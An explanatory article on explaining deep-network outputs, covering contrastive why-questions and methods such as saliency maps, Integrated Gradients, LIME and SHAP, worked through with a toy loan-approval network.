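# Feature attribution, nearest examples and decision logs as explanations of deep-learning outputs

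## Why similar inputs can get different outputs, and what counts as an explanation

Feature attribution, example-based explanation and decision logging are ways to explain the output of a deep network, the kind of machine-learning model behind most current image classifiers, chatbots and AI agents. Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the result. Example-based explanation points to similar cases, or to the training data that most affected the result. A decision log records what a system received, ran and returned. People use these tools when a network produces different outputs for similar cases. For example, a lender's model may approve one applicant and refuse a nearly identical one, or a classifier may give two almost identical scans different diagnoses.

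### From features to an output

A deep network is a mathematical function. Its input is a list of numbers, called features, which may represent pixels, words or the columns of a loan application. The network passes them through layers of simple arithmetic to compute a score, and a further rule turns the score into an output. For a yes-or-no decision, the rule is often a fixed threshold that the score has to exceed. When there are many classes, the network computes a score for each, and the output is the class with the highest score. Each inner layer represents the input as a new list of numbers, called an embedding, and inputs that the network treats similarly tend to have embeddings that are close together.

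The constants in this arithmetic come from training. An algorithm runs the network on training examples, which are usually inputs paired with the output the developers want, and adjusts the constants until the scores fit. For a trained network, the gradient lists how fast the score would rise or fall if each feature alone changed very slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the gradient as the natural counterpart of the coefficients in a linear model.

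A very small network shows the parts at work. Suppose a lender looks at years in the present job, x1, and months of savings, x2, and two applicants are alike in everything else. The score is the smaller of the two numbers, s = min(x1, x2). A network can compute it with one ReLU unit, a component that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero:

s = x1 − max(0, x1 − x2)

Applicant A has one year in the job and three months of savings, so the input is (1, 3). Here x1 − x2 is −2, the unit outputs 0, and the score is 1. Applicant B, with input (0, 0), scores 0. Approval needs a score above 0.5, so A gets the loan and B does not. The function and the two points come from Sundararajan and colleagues' paper, but the loan scenario does not.

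### How similar cases come apart

Sometimes similar inputs get different outputs only because their scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Two applicants at (0.51, 3) and (0.49, 3) differ by about a week of employment, and their scores are 0.51 and 0.49. The network treats them almost identically, yet only one is approved. Anyone looking for a major difference between them won't find one, and may invent one instead.

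In other cases, a small difference between inputs produces a large difference in scores. Adversarial examples are the extreme case, in which someone alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, to change the output. Small changes to many features can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose a 100-by-100 image has pixel brightness from 0 to 1, and the score's gradient has size 0.01 at each of its 10,000 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score increases it by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, although no pixel has visibly changed. This can't happen in the loan network, because its score never changes by more than the larger of the changes in its two features. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) attributes adversarial behaviour to boundaries between outputs that are both strongly non-linear and high-dimensional,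 but the pixel example suggests that high dimensionality alone can be enough.

A network may also represent two inputs very differently even when they look similar to a person. For example, a person sees the same dog in two photographs, one taken on grass and one on snow. If the network has come to rely on backgrounds, the embeddings of the two photographs may be far apart.

Finally, the outputs may differ even though the features are identical, because something else has changed. The developer may have installed a new version of the model. A chatbot may have received different instructions or different retrieved documents along with the same question. Many language models also pick their words partly at random, so a second run can give a different answer. In these cases, comparing the two inputs won't reveal the cause.

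### Four questions behind one "why"

Researchers have not agreed on what an explanation of a network's output is. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to review 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that only 11% formally defined the goal. The figure is approximate, because the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks. Philosophers have done more to define explanation, beginning with the question it is supposed to answer.

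When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied, "because that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed them rather than leaving them alone. The alternative a questioner has in mind is called the foil, and an explanation that addresses the wrong foil can be true but useless. In 2002, the philosophers of science Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber sorted why-questions into one type about a plain fact and three types about contrasts.

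| Question | General form | For the loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does a have property P? | Why did A get approval? |
| P-contrast (properties) | Why does a have P rather than P′? | Why did A get approval rather than a refusal? |
| O-contrast (objects) | Why does a have P while b has P′? | Why did A get approval while B got a refusal? |
| T-contrast (times) | Why does a have P now but P′ earlier? | Why did A get approval in June but a refusal in May, on the same figures? |

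People who ask "why?" rarely say which alternative, or foil, they have in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, had people read 15 short scenes, each ending in an event and a why-question, and pick the foil that the questioner had in mind. Other groups judged what was likely to happen next in each scene, which alternative was closest to the actual event, and what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened predicted the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. When language models did the same task, their top choice matched the human one in 12 scenes for Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. The scenes were about everyday events such as opening a window, so they are only indirect evidence about people who question a credit decision. Still, a refused applicant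 who asks "why?" may well be thinking of a neighbour who got the loan, and an explanation from a tool that supplies its own foil will not address that comparison.

### What a contrast requires

The best-known account of contrastive explanation is the philosopher Peter Lipton's. His Difference Condition, as worded in 1990, says that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must name something that caused P and point out that nothing corresponding to it occurred in the case where Q did not happen. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton discusses the case of Smith and Jones, of whom only Smith developed paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains the contrast. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain why he rather than Jones became ill. David Lewis had earlier proposed an easier test, which requires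 only a cause of the first outcome that would not have been a cause of the second. Smith's syphilis passes this test even if Jones was also infected, because it would not have caused paresis in Jones. Lipton took this as a reason to reject the test.

Finding a difference between two inputs is therefore only part of explaining why their outputs differ. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, imagine two neighbouring cities that have always both had cholera after heavy rain, until one year only one of them does. The healthy city has just finished a sewage system. That explains the contrast only if there is separate evidence that sewers prevent cholera, because the cities will also differ in many unrelated ways. Similarly, two loan applications with different outcomes may differ in ways that didn't affect the decision, so listing the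 differences isn't enough to explain it.

Lipton also had a view of why people bring in a second case at all. What the questioner would really like to compare with Smith is Smith himself, had he stayed healthy. Nobody can observe that, so Jones stands in for him. With a network the restriction largely falls away: anyone with access to it can alter a feature of A's application, run it again and look at the score. (A changed input that reverses the output is a counterfactual explanation.)

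In *Explanation and determination*, Victor Gijsbers (2011) thinks that Lipton conflated two things. He treats "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" as two questions, why Smith got it and why Jones did not, and the answer applies one generalisation twice. Gijsbers calls this a contrast of parallels. The description fits a network unusually well, because the generalisation is the network's own function, which can be applied exactly to each case. It also means an account of A alone, however detailed, leaves half of an O-contrast unanswered, a point on which Lipton and Gijsbers agree.

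One problem Lipton left open is how to explain different outcomes when the two cases differ in several ways, as A and B do. If B had A's year in the job, the input would be (1, 0), which still scores 0. If B had A's three months of savings instead, the input would be (0, 3), which also scores 0. B would be approved only with both. The computer scientist Tim Miller, whose 2019 survey brought much of this philosophy into AI research, later recast Lipton's condition in terms of structural causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on others. In his version, an explanation pairs the values that some variables had in one case with the different values they had in the other, and each set of values must have helped cause the outcome in its own case. By that standard, an explanation of why A and B got different outcomes should include both years in the job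 and savings.

A definition that requires the shortest explanation gives a slightly different result. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) treats the O-contrast as a problem in logic. Its motivating case is two people with similar backgrounds but different credit risk levels. A solution has three parts: a formula true of the first case, a contrasting formula true of the second, and a formula for the context they share. Each case's own formula, joined with the shared one, must guarantee its outcome, and the whole must be as short as possible. Write p for "x1 is above 0.5" and q for "x2 is above 0.5". The shortest solution for A and B gives "p and q" for A and either "not p" or "not q" for B, since either shortfall guarantees refusal. The definition therefore settles what A needed but leaves it arbitrary which of B's shortcomings to mention, which B might reasonably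 want to know.

### The question each tool answers

Feature attribution starts from a single input. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list of each feature's contribution to the score relative to a baseline, a reference input that models the absence of whatever might be responsible. For object recognition, they suggest a black image. The result bears on a P-contrast with the baseline as the foil, which asks why the input got this score rather than the baseline's. Developers can choose another foil. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) explains the margin between two classes' scores in terms of visual concepts extracted from the network, so that a user can see what favoured one class over a similar-looking rival, but the question is still about one image. To address an O-contrast, someone has to use the other case as the baseline. B already serves as the baseline in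 the original version of the example, which uses (0, 0).

Example-based tools do supply a second case. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) explains an output with the nearest training example that has a different label, partly because a real case is sure to be realistic. *ReasonX* (2026) similarly defines a contrastive explanation as an instance similar to the original but with a different predicted outcome. This has the form of an O-contrast, but the tool supplies only B, and the user has to work out which of the differences between A and B mattered. Tools that trace an output to influential training examples instead address how the network came to treat A as it does, which is closer to a plain-fact question.

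Decision logs fit the T-contrast. If A's application failed in May and succeeded in June with the same figures, records of both runs can show that the lender changed the model or moved the threshold in between. An attribution or a neighbouring case alone would not show that. But a list of changes is open to the cholera objection, and finding out which change was responsible requires another run with only one of them made.

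### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation may address the right question and still misdescribe the network. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be how the model reached the prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

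Better decisions by people who see an explanation also don't prove that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, while learning nothing about how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats usefulness as a third quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely enough, with an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on an output. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

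Jacovi and Goldberg find that many of the competing tests of faithfulness assume that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. The applicants at 0.51 and 0.49 have nearly the same inputs, and the model does nearly the same arithmetic for both, yet the decisions are opposite. This contradicts the assumption if "decision" means the output, but not if it means the score.

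Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be faithful everywhere, since an explanation simplifies the model and must go wrong on some inputs. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given neighbourhood of similar inputs. To explain why two near-identical cases got different outputs, a method needs to be faithful in the neighbourhood containing both, and a method that is faithful on average may not be faithful there.

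## Saliency maps and other gradient methods

Gradient methods compute a feature attribution, one number per input feature, from the derivatives of a trained network's score for a single input. The score is usually that of the predicted class. For an image, software draws the numbers as a heat map called a saliency map. The methods require access to the network's internals, but the simplest ones take little computation. A single backward pass, a calculation that runs from the score back through the layers, gives the derivatives for all features at once.

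### Plain gradient maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such maps for a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs. Near a given image, the score is roughly a linear function, S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient at that image. Each colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest in absolute value. A small change to a bright pixel would move the score more than the same change to a darker one. The researchers expected the bright pixels to lie on the object. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, they got 46.4% of images wrong with five guesses per image. The winner got 29.9% wrong but, unlike them, had trained on object positions.

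In the loan network, applicant A has the input (1, 3), and the score is the smaller number, x1. The gradient at A is therefore (1, 0), which means that slightly more time in the job would raise the score and slightly more savings would not. This is correct for small changes to A's application, but it does not involve applicant B.

### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered far from the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate at very small scales. They tracked the derivatives for one pixel while gradually adding noise to an image, stopping at a level too low for a person to notice. The network classified every version correctly, yet the derivatives changed a great deal. Two nearly identical inputs can therefore have different gradient maps even when the network assigns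 them the same class.

SmoothGrad averages the speckle away. It adds random noise to the input n times, computes a gradient map M for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the results more coherent than plain gradient maps. However, they judged the maps only by eye, and acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect how the network decides. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining noise to copies whose pixel values fall outside the valid range.

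Smoothing makes saliency maps less useful for comparing similar inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the score function, so the map describes the blurred function rather than the network itself. If two inputs are much closer together than the width of the blur, their smoothed maps will be almost the same, even if the network gives them different outputs.

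### Grad-CAM and coarse maps

Some pixel-level maps also change very little with the class being explained. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows this for guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the method's maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical.

Grad-CAM works on an inner layer instead of the pixels. An image classifier of the convolutional type contains layers of filters, and each filter produces a grid showing how strongly it responds at each position in the image. Grad-CAM takes the grids A₁, A₂ and so on from the last such layer and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell. The average gradient over a grid becomes that grid's weight, αₖ. The map is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values set to zero:

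Grad-CAM = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

For the cat-and-dog photograph, the "tiger cat" map covered only the cat. In a test that allowed one guess at an object's location, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for plain gradient maps on the same network.

The map is coarse because the last grids in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used had only 14 by 14 cells. They acknowledge that the map can locate the cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat". Their remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, enlarges the map and multiplies it by the guided-backpropagation map, which brings out stripes and pointed ears. But Sarpong and Commey cite a finding that guided backpropagation gives similar-looking maps when random numbers replace the network's trained constants, so the added detail may come from the photograph.

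### Saturation

A feature can be responsible for a score and still have a gradient of zero, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If x is months of savings, an applicant with two months of savings gets a score of 1 entirely because of those savings, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0.

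Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. In a linear model, the product is exactly what the feature adds to the score. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out that the method does not solve the saturation problem, because a zero gradient still gives a zero product. They add that it implicitly compares the input with an all-zero input. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is coded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network has recognised the ball.

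*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that starts with the score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. In the basic rule, each unit divides its share, called relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. If a unit has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score. Bach and colleagues define the method by such constraints and accept that many rules satisfy them. According to Shrikumar and colleagues, the original rules amount to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor and some numerical adjustments, so saturation affects them too.

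Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, also runs the network on a reference input and passes back each unit's difference from its reference value. In the savings example with a reference of 0, the score differs from its reference value by 1, and DeepLIFT attributes all of that difference to savings. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and relevance propagation can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function but have different internal structures.

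### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as an alternative, avoids both problems. It collects gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves from one to the other. The attribution for feature i is the feature's total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

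IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the score. In the savings example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Because the formula uses only the gradients of F, two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.

The method also has the completeness property, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores:

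Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

To prove completeness, let g(α) be the score at a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the gradient for feature i. Integrating that slope from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus it also gives g(1) − g(0). Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5%, and they recommend checking this with completeness.

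Completeness fixes the total but not how the features share it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the general difficulty: there are as many unknowns as features and only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many attributions fit. A different path from baseline to input can give a different split. In the loan network, suppose the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 3). If savings (x2) rise first and then years in the job (x1), the score changes only during the second step, so x1 gets all the credit. In the opposite order, x2 gets it all. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features that are interchangeable in the function and have the same value as each other in both the input and the baseline.

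### Why a black baseline is arbitrary

Sundararajan and colleagues consider the black image a natural baseline because it contains no objects and its score is near zero. They warn that a low score alone does not make an image a good baseline. Someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but using it as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope picture in the attributions for an elephant photograph.

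A black baseline can hide black parts of the object, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero wherever the image is as black as the baseline. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), the map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. A white baseline would hide the white parts. The same article describes a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a patient whose blood sugar is zero gets an attribution of zero for it, although that level would be fatal.

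Other baselines involve different assumptions. A blurred copy of the image favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, so attributions have to be averaged over many noisy baselines. Expected gradients averages attributions over baselines drawn from the training images. The article compared these choices by deleting the pixels that each map ranked highest and measuring how far the score fell. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did well, but the blurred baseline did especially well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them. The article did not conclude which baseline was best, and completeness can't be used to choose one because it holds for all of them.

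### Using the second input as the baseline

When the baseline is the other case in an O-contrast, completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the two cases' scores. Any feature with the same value in both cases gets zero attribution. This was a defect with a black-image baseline, but here Lipton's Difference Condition requires it.

For the two applicants, the line from B at (0, 0) to A at (1, 3) passes through the points (α, 3α). Years in the job is the smaller number along the line, so the gradient is (1, 0) throughout. The attributions are 1 × 1 = 1 for x1 and 3 × 0 = 0 for x2, so all the credit goes to years in the job. The attributions add up to 1, the difference between the two scores.

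This explanation is incomplete for B, who also needed savings. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss the same function and reference point, because one version of DeepLIFT also gives all the credit to the smaller input. They consider this misleading, since both inputs matter to a minimum, and designed a second rule to address it. Sundararajan and colleagues compare (1, 0) with the equal split that Shapley values give, and write that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective". The result (1, 0) correctly shows what held the score back along this line, but if B wants to know what would have to change, it leaves out the savings.

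When there are more than two classes, the user must also choose which score to explain. Suppose a network labels one image "cat" and a similar one "dog". The cat score may be nearly the same for both, with most of the change coming from a higher dog score for the second image. *Contrastive Concept Importance* applies Integrated Gradients to the margin between two classes' scores, and one could also use the second image as the baseline. If the cat-minus-dog margin is 2 for the first image and −1 for the second, the attributions would then add up to 3, the full change in the margin.

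### Comparing two heat maps by eye

A more common way to compare two cases is to make a heat map for each and look for differences, but this can mislead. In the loan network, suppose applicant C has two years in the job and no savings. The input is (2, 0), the score is 0, and the lender refuses the loan. With the usual baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) for A and (0, 0) for C. Although C has been in the job twice as long as A, comparing these attributions suggests that A got the loan because of time in the job and that C had too little of it.

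With C as the baseline for A, the line runs from (2, 0) to (1, 3). Savings are the smaller number on the first half of the line, and years in the job on the second. The attributions are −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 for years in the job and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for savings, which again add up to 1. They explain why C did worse much better than the separate attributions for A and C do. The totals of those also differ by 1, but each set is based on a comparison with zeros, and subtracting one from the other doesn't give a comparison of A with C.

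Heat maps add a problem of scale. Smilkov and colleagues found that the way numbers are converted into colours strongly affects the impression a map makes. Software may show absolute values, which hides whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, and it often caps the highest values so that a few pixels don't leave the rest black. If it also scales each map so that its highest value is brightest, equally bright spots on two maps can stand for very different amounts. For the applicants at (0.51, 3) and (0.49, 3), the attribution from one to the other is (0.02, 0), which shows how close the decision was, but after scaling, that 0.02 would appear at full brightness.

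A saliency map shows where the network responded, but not what it detected there. If a classifier gives two almost identical scans different diagnoses, both maps may highlight the same spot in the lung without revealing what differed there. Different methods can also produce different maps for the same image. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows nine methods producing clearly different maps for one photograph of a bird.

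### Attribution between paired images

Photographs are harder to compare than loan applications, because feature i is only a position in the frame. The same pixel may show an ear in one picture of an animal and grass in another, in which case subtracting one picture from the other means little. Several methods therefore generate the second image. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2020) uses the closest realistic image of the rival class as the baseline. *IG2* (2024) similarly requires a baseline that belongs to the other class, looks realistic and is related to the input. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses generated counterfactuals as baselines for medical data.

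In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) tested how much a paired image helps. For each pair of classes, they trained a cycle-GAN, a network that translates images of one class into the other while mostly preserving orientation, lighting and background. They kept a translation only if the classifier gave the new class a score of at least 0.8. They then adapted Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and other methods to use the translated image as the baseline.

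To judge a map, they copied its highest-ranked pixels from the original image into the translated one and ran the classifier on the hybrid. If a small patch is enough to restore the original class, the map has highlighted something the classifier uses to tell the two images apart. Their measure ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when fewer pixels are enough.

| Images | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Integrated Gradients, paired image as baseline | Plain pixel difference | Random map |
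|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Fruit-fly synapses | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Odd or even number of triangles | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Which of three shapes is missing | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

The paired baseline did better on all four sets. On the missing-shape images, the ordinary version did no better than a random map. Part of the gap is due to the test, which scored every map on how well it separated one particular pair, a comparison that was not built into the ordinary maps. As the pixel-difference column shows, subtracting one image from the other, without consulting the classifier, did as well or slightly better on three of the four sets. On those three, most of the benefit therefore came from the translation, which had already removed irrelevant differences. Integrated Gradients clearly added something only on the synapses,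 which are electron-microscope images that the classifier sorts by neurotransmitter, the chemical a synapse releases. Human experts cannot do this by eye. The maps there pointed to details such as a subtle change of intensity in the gap between the cells.

The method needs a trained translator for every pair of classes, so 1,000 classes would require 499,500 translators. The classes also have to look fairly alike, and Eckstein and colleagues left out every image whose translation failed. The main limitation is that the second image is synthetic. Someone who asks why two real patients got different diagnoses has two real scans, which will differ in many ways that a translated pair would not.

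### What happens between the two inputs

Integrated Gradients depends on the gradient at every point between the baseline and the input, and many of those points may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, and the midpoint between a tenant and a homeowner is an applicant who is half of each. Sarpong and Commey note that training does not constrain the gradients in such regions. The completeness check can't detect this problem because the attributions add up to the correct total however strange the intermediate inputs are.

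With a black baseline, most of the attribution can come from very dark, unrealistic versions of the photograph. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the score along the path and shows it rising early, while the image is still very dark, and then flattening. Even with a realistic baseline, the images in between can still be unrealistic. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path that changes the least important pixels first, and its maps have less noise outside the object. It keeps completeness, but according to Sarpong and Commey it no longer guarantees equal treatment of interchangeable features.

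For two nearly identical images this matters less, because every image between them looks like both. But the difference in score may be spread too thinly across the pixels to see. In the earlier example of a 10,000-pixel image, a shift of 0.01 at every pixel raised the score by 1. If the gradient stays at 0.01 along the way, Integrated Gradients from the original to the shifted image gives each pixel 0.0001. The attributions correctly add up to 1, but the heat map is the same colour everywhere.

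## Shapley values and other methods that change the input

Another way to measure a feature's contribution is to change the feature, run the network again and see how the score changes. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all work this way. They usually take more computation than a gradient, but they need no access to the network's internals, so they can explain any model that accepts new inputs, including one that a company offers only through a web interface.

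### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability of the correct class fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and if a ball remained in view, the top class became "tennis ball". The size of the square affects the resulting map of outputs. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and preferred 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

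Changing one part at a time can give the parts too much credit or too little. In the loan network, applicant A's score is the smaller of years in the job (1) and months of savings (3), so it is 1. Setting either feature to zero reduces the score to 0, so occlusion credits each feature with 1. The credits add up to 2, although A scores only 1 more than an applicant with zero for both features. Parts get too little credit when either one is enough on its own. If a network can recognize a cat from either ear, covering only one ear doesn't change the output, so both ears get zero credit.

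### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, changes several parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. For images, this means turning patches grey.
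3. Run the model on every copy. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a limited number of parts. Its coefficients are the attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

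For applicant A, suppose that removing a feature sets it to zero. The original application scores 1 and the three altered copies score 0. Suppose also that the original has a weight of 1, each copy with one feature removed has a weight of 0.5, and the copy with both removed has a weight of 0.25. The fitted line then has a coefficient of 0.67 for each feature and gives A a score of 0.89. With equal weights, the coefficients are 0.5 and A's fitted score is 0.75. The attribution therefore depends on how the user defines closeness, and the line may not match the actual score even for the case it explains.

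Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line may not fit a model that is strongly non-linear near the input. They also point out that removing patches can't explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour is everywhere. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the line introduces uncertainty. This is a particular problem when two inputs are nearly identical, because their altered copies will be too, so a difference between their LIME explanations may come from the random sampling.

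### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are features, and the payoff v(S) is the model's score when only the features in the set S are present. Imagine adding the features one at a time and crediting each with the change in score when it joins. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

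φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. M is the total number of features, and |S| is the number in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. They proved that, for a given v, only Shapley values combine completeness, zero attribution for missing features, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set, that feature's attribution does not fall.

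Exact calculation needs the score for every possible set of features. M features have 2^M sets, which is about a million for 20 features and more than a thousand trillion for 50. Fast exact algorithms exist for models made of decision trees, but for deep networks the usual approach is to sample, most simply by drawing random orders and averaging the changes. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, fits a line as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single explanation takes 500 extra runs of the model with SHAP's default settings and 5,000 with LIME's.

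### Choosing the baseline

Most models can't process an input with a feature missing, so software has to fill the gap with another value. SHAP programs usually take it from a sample of the training data and average the results. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, break this average into what they call single-reference games, each of which uses one baseline r. The payoff for a set S is

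v(S) = f(values from x for the features in S, and from r for the rest) − f(r)

where f is the model's score and x is the input. Merrick and Taly proved that attributions against a whole group of baselines are the average of the attributions against each member. A SHAP explanation is therefore an average of many pairwise comparisons, even if the user never chose whom to compare with.

They recommend choosing the baseline to fit the question. To explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, for instance, they would compare it only with essays that got an A−, the next grade up. They also examined a model of default risk that gave a high-income borrower a score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. The borrower's credit score, income and debt ratio each got an attribution of 0.00 when compared with all applications, which averaged 0.14. They got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when compared only with accepted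 applications, which averaged 0.05. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11 respectively.

Averaging can also hide a feature's importance. In a model of bicycle hire, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals out of a predicted 210, because its positive and negative values largely cancelled out. Yet it had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. With a sample of 100 baselines, the 95% confidence interval for the average ran from −36 to 15.

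For an O-contrast, the baseline is again the other case. If the questioner has no particular person in mind, the baseline can be a group of similar cases with the other output. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, use the 100 nearest training cases for which the model predicted a different outcome. The explanation then compares a rejected applicant with similar people whom the model accepted, rather than with applicants in general.

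Albini and colleagues tested the idea on two credit datasets and one about wine, using models made of decision trees. For each dataset, they simulated up to 4,000 rejected applicants, who changed only the few features the explanation ranked highest until the decision reversed. Explanations based on similar accepted cases led to smaller changes more often than those based on the training set or on all accepted cases. The simulated applicants followed fixed rules, so real people may respond differently.

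The simulated applicants also needed to know which way to change each feature, and a Shapley value doesn't provide that. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x and the score both average 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets an attribution of +2, but raising x further lowers the score. Albini and colleagues therefore add an arrow that points from the applicant's value towards the comparison group's average.

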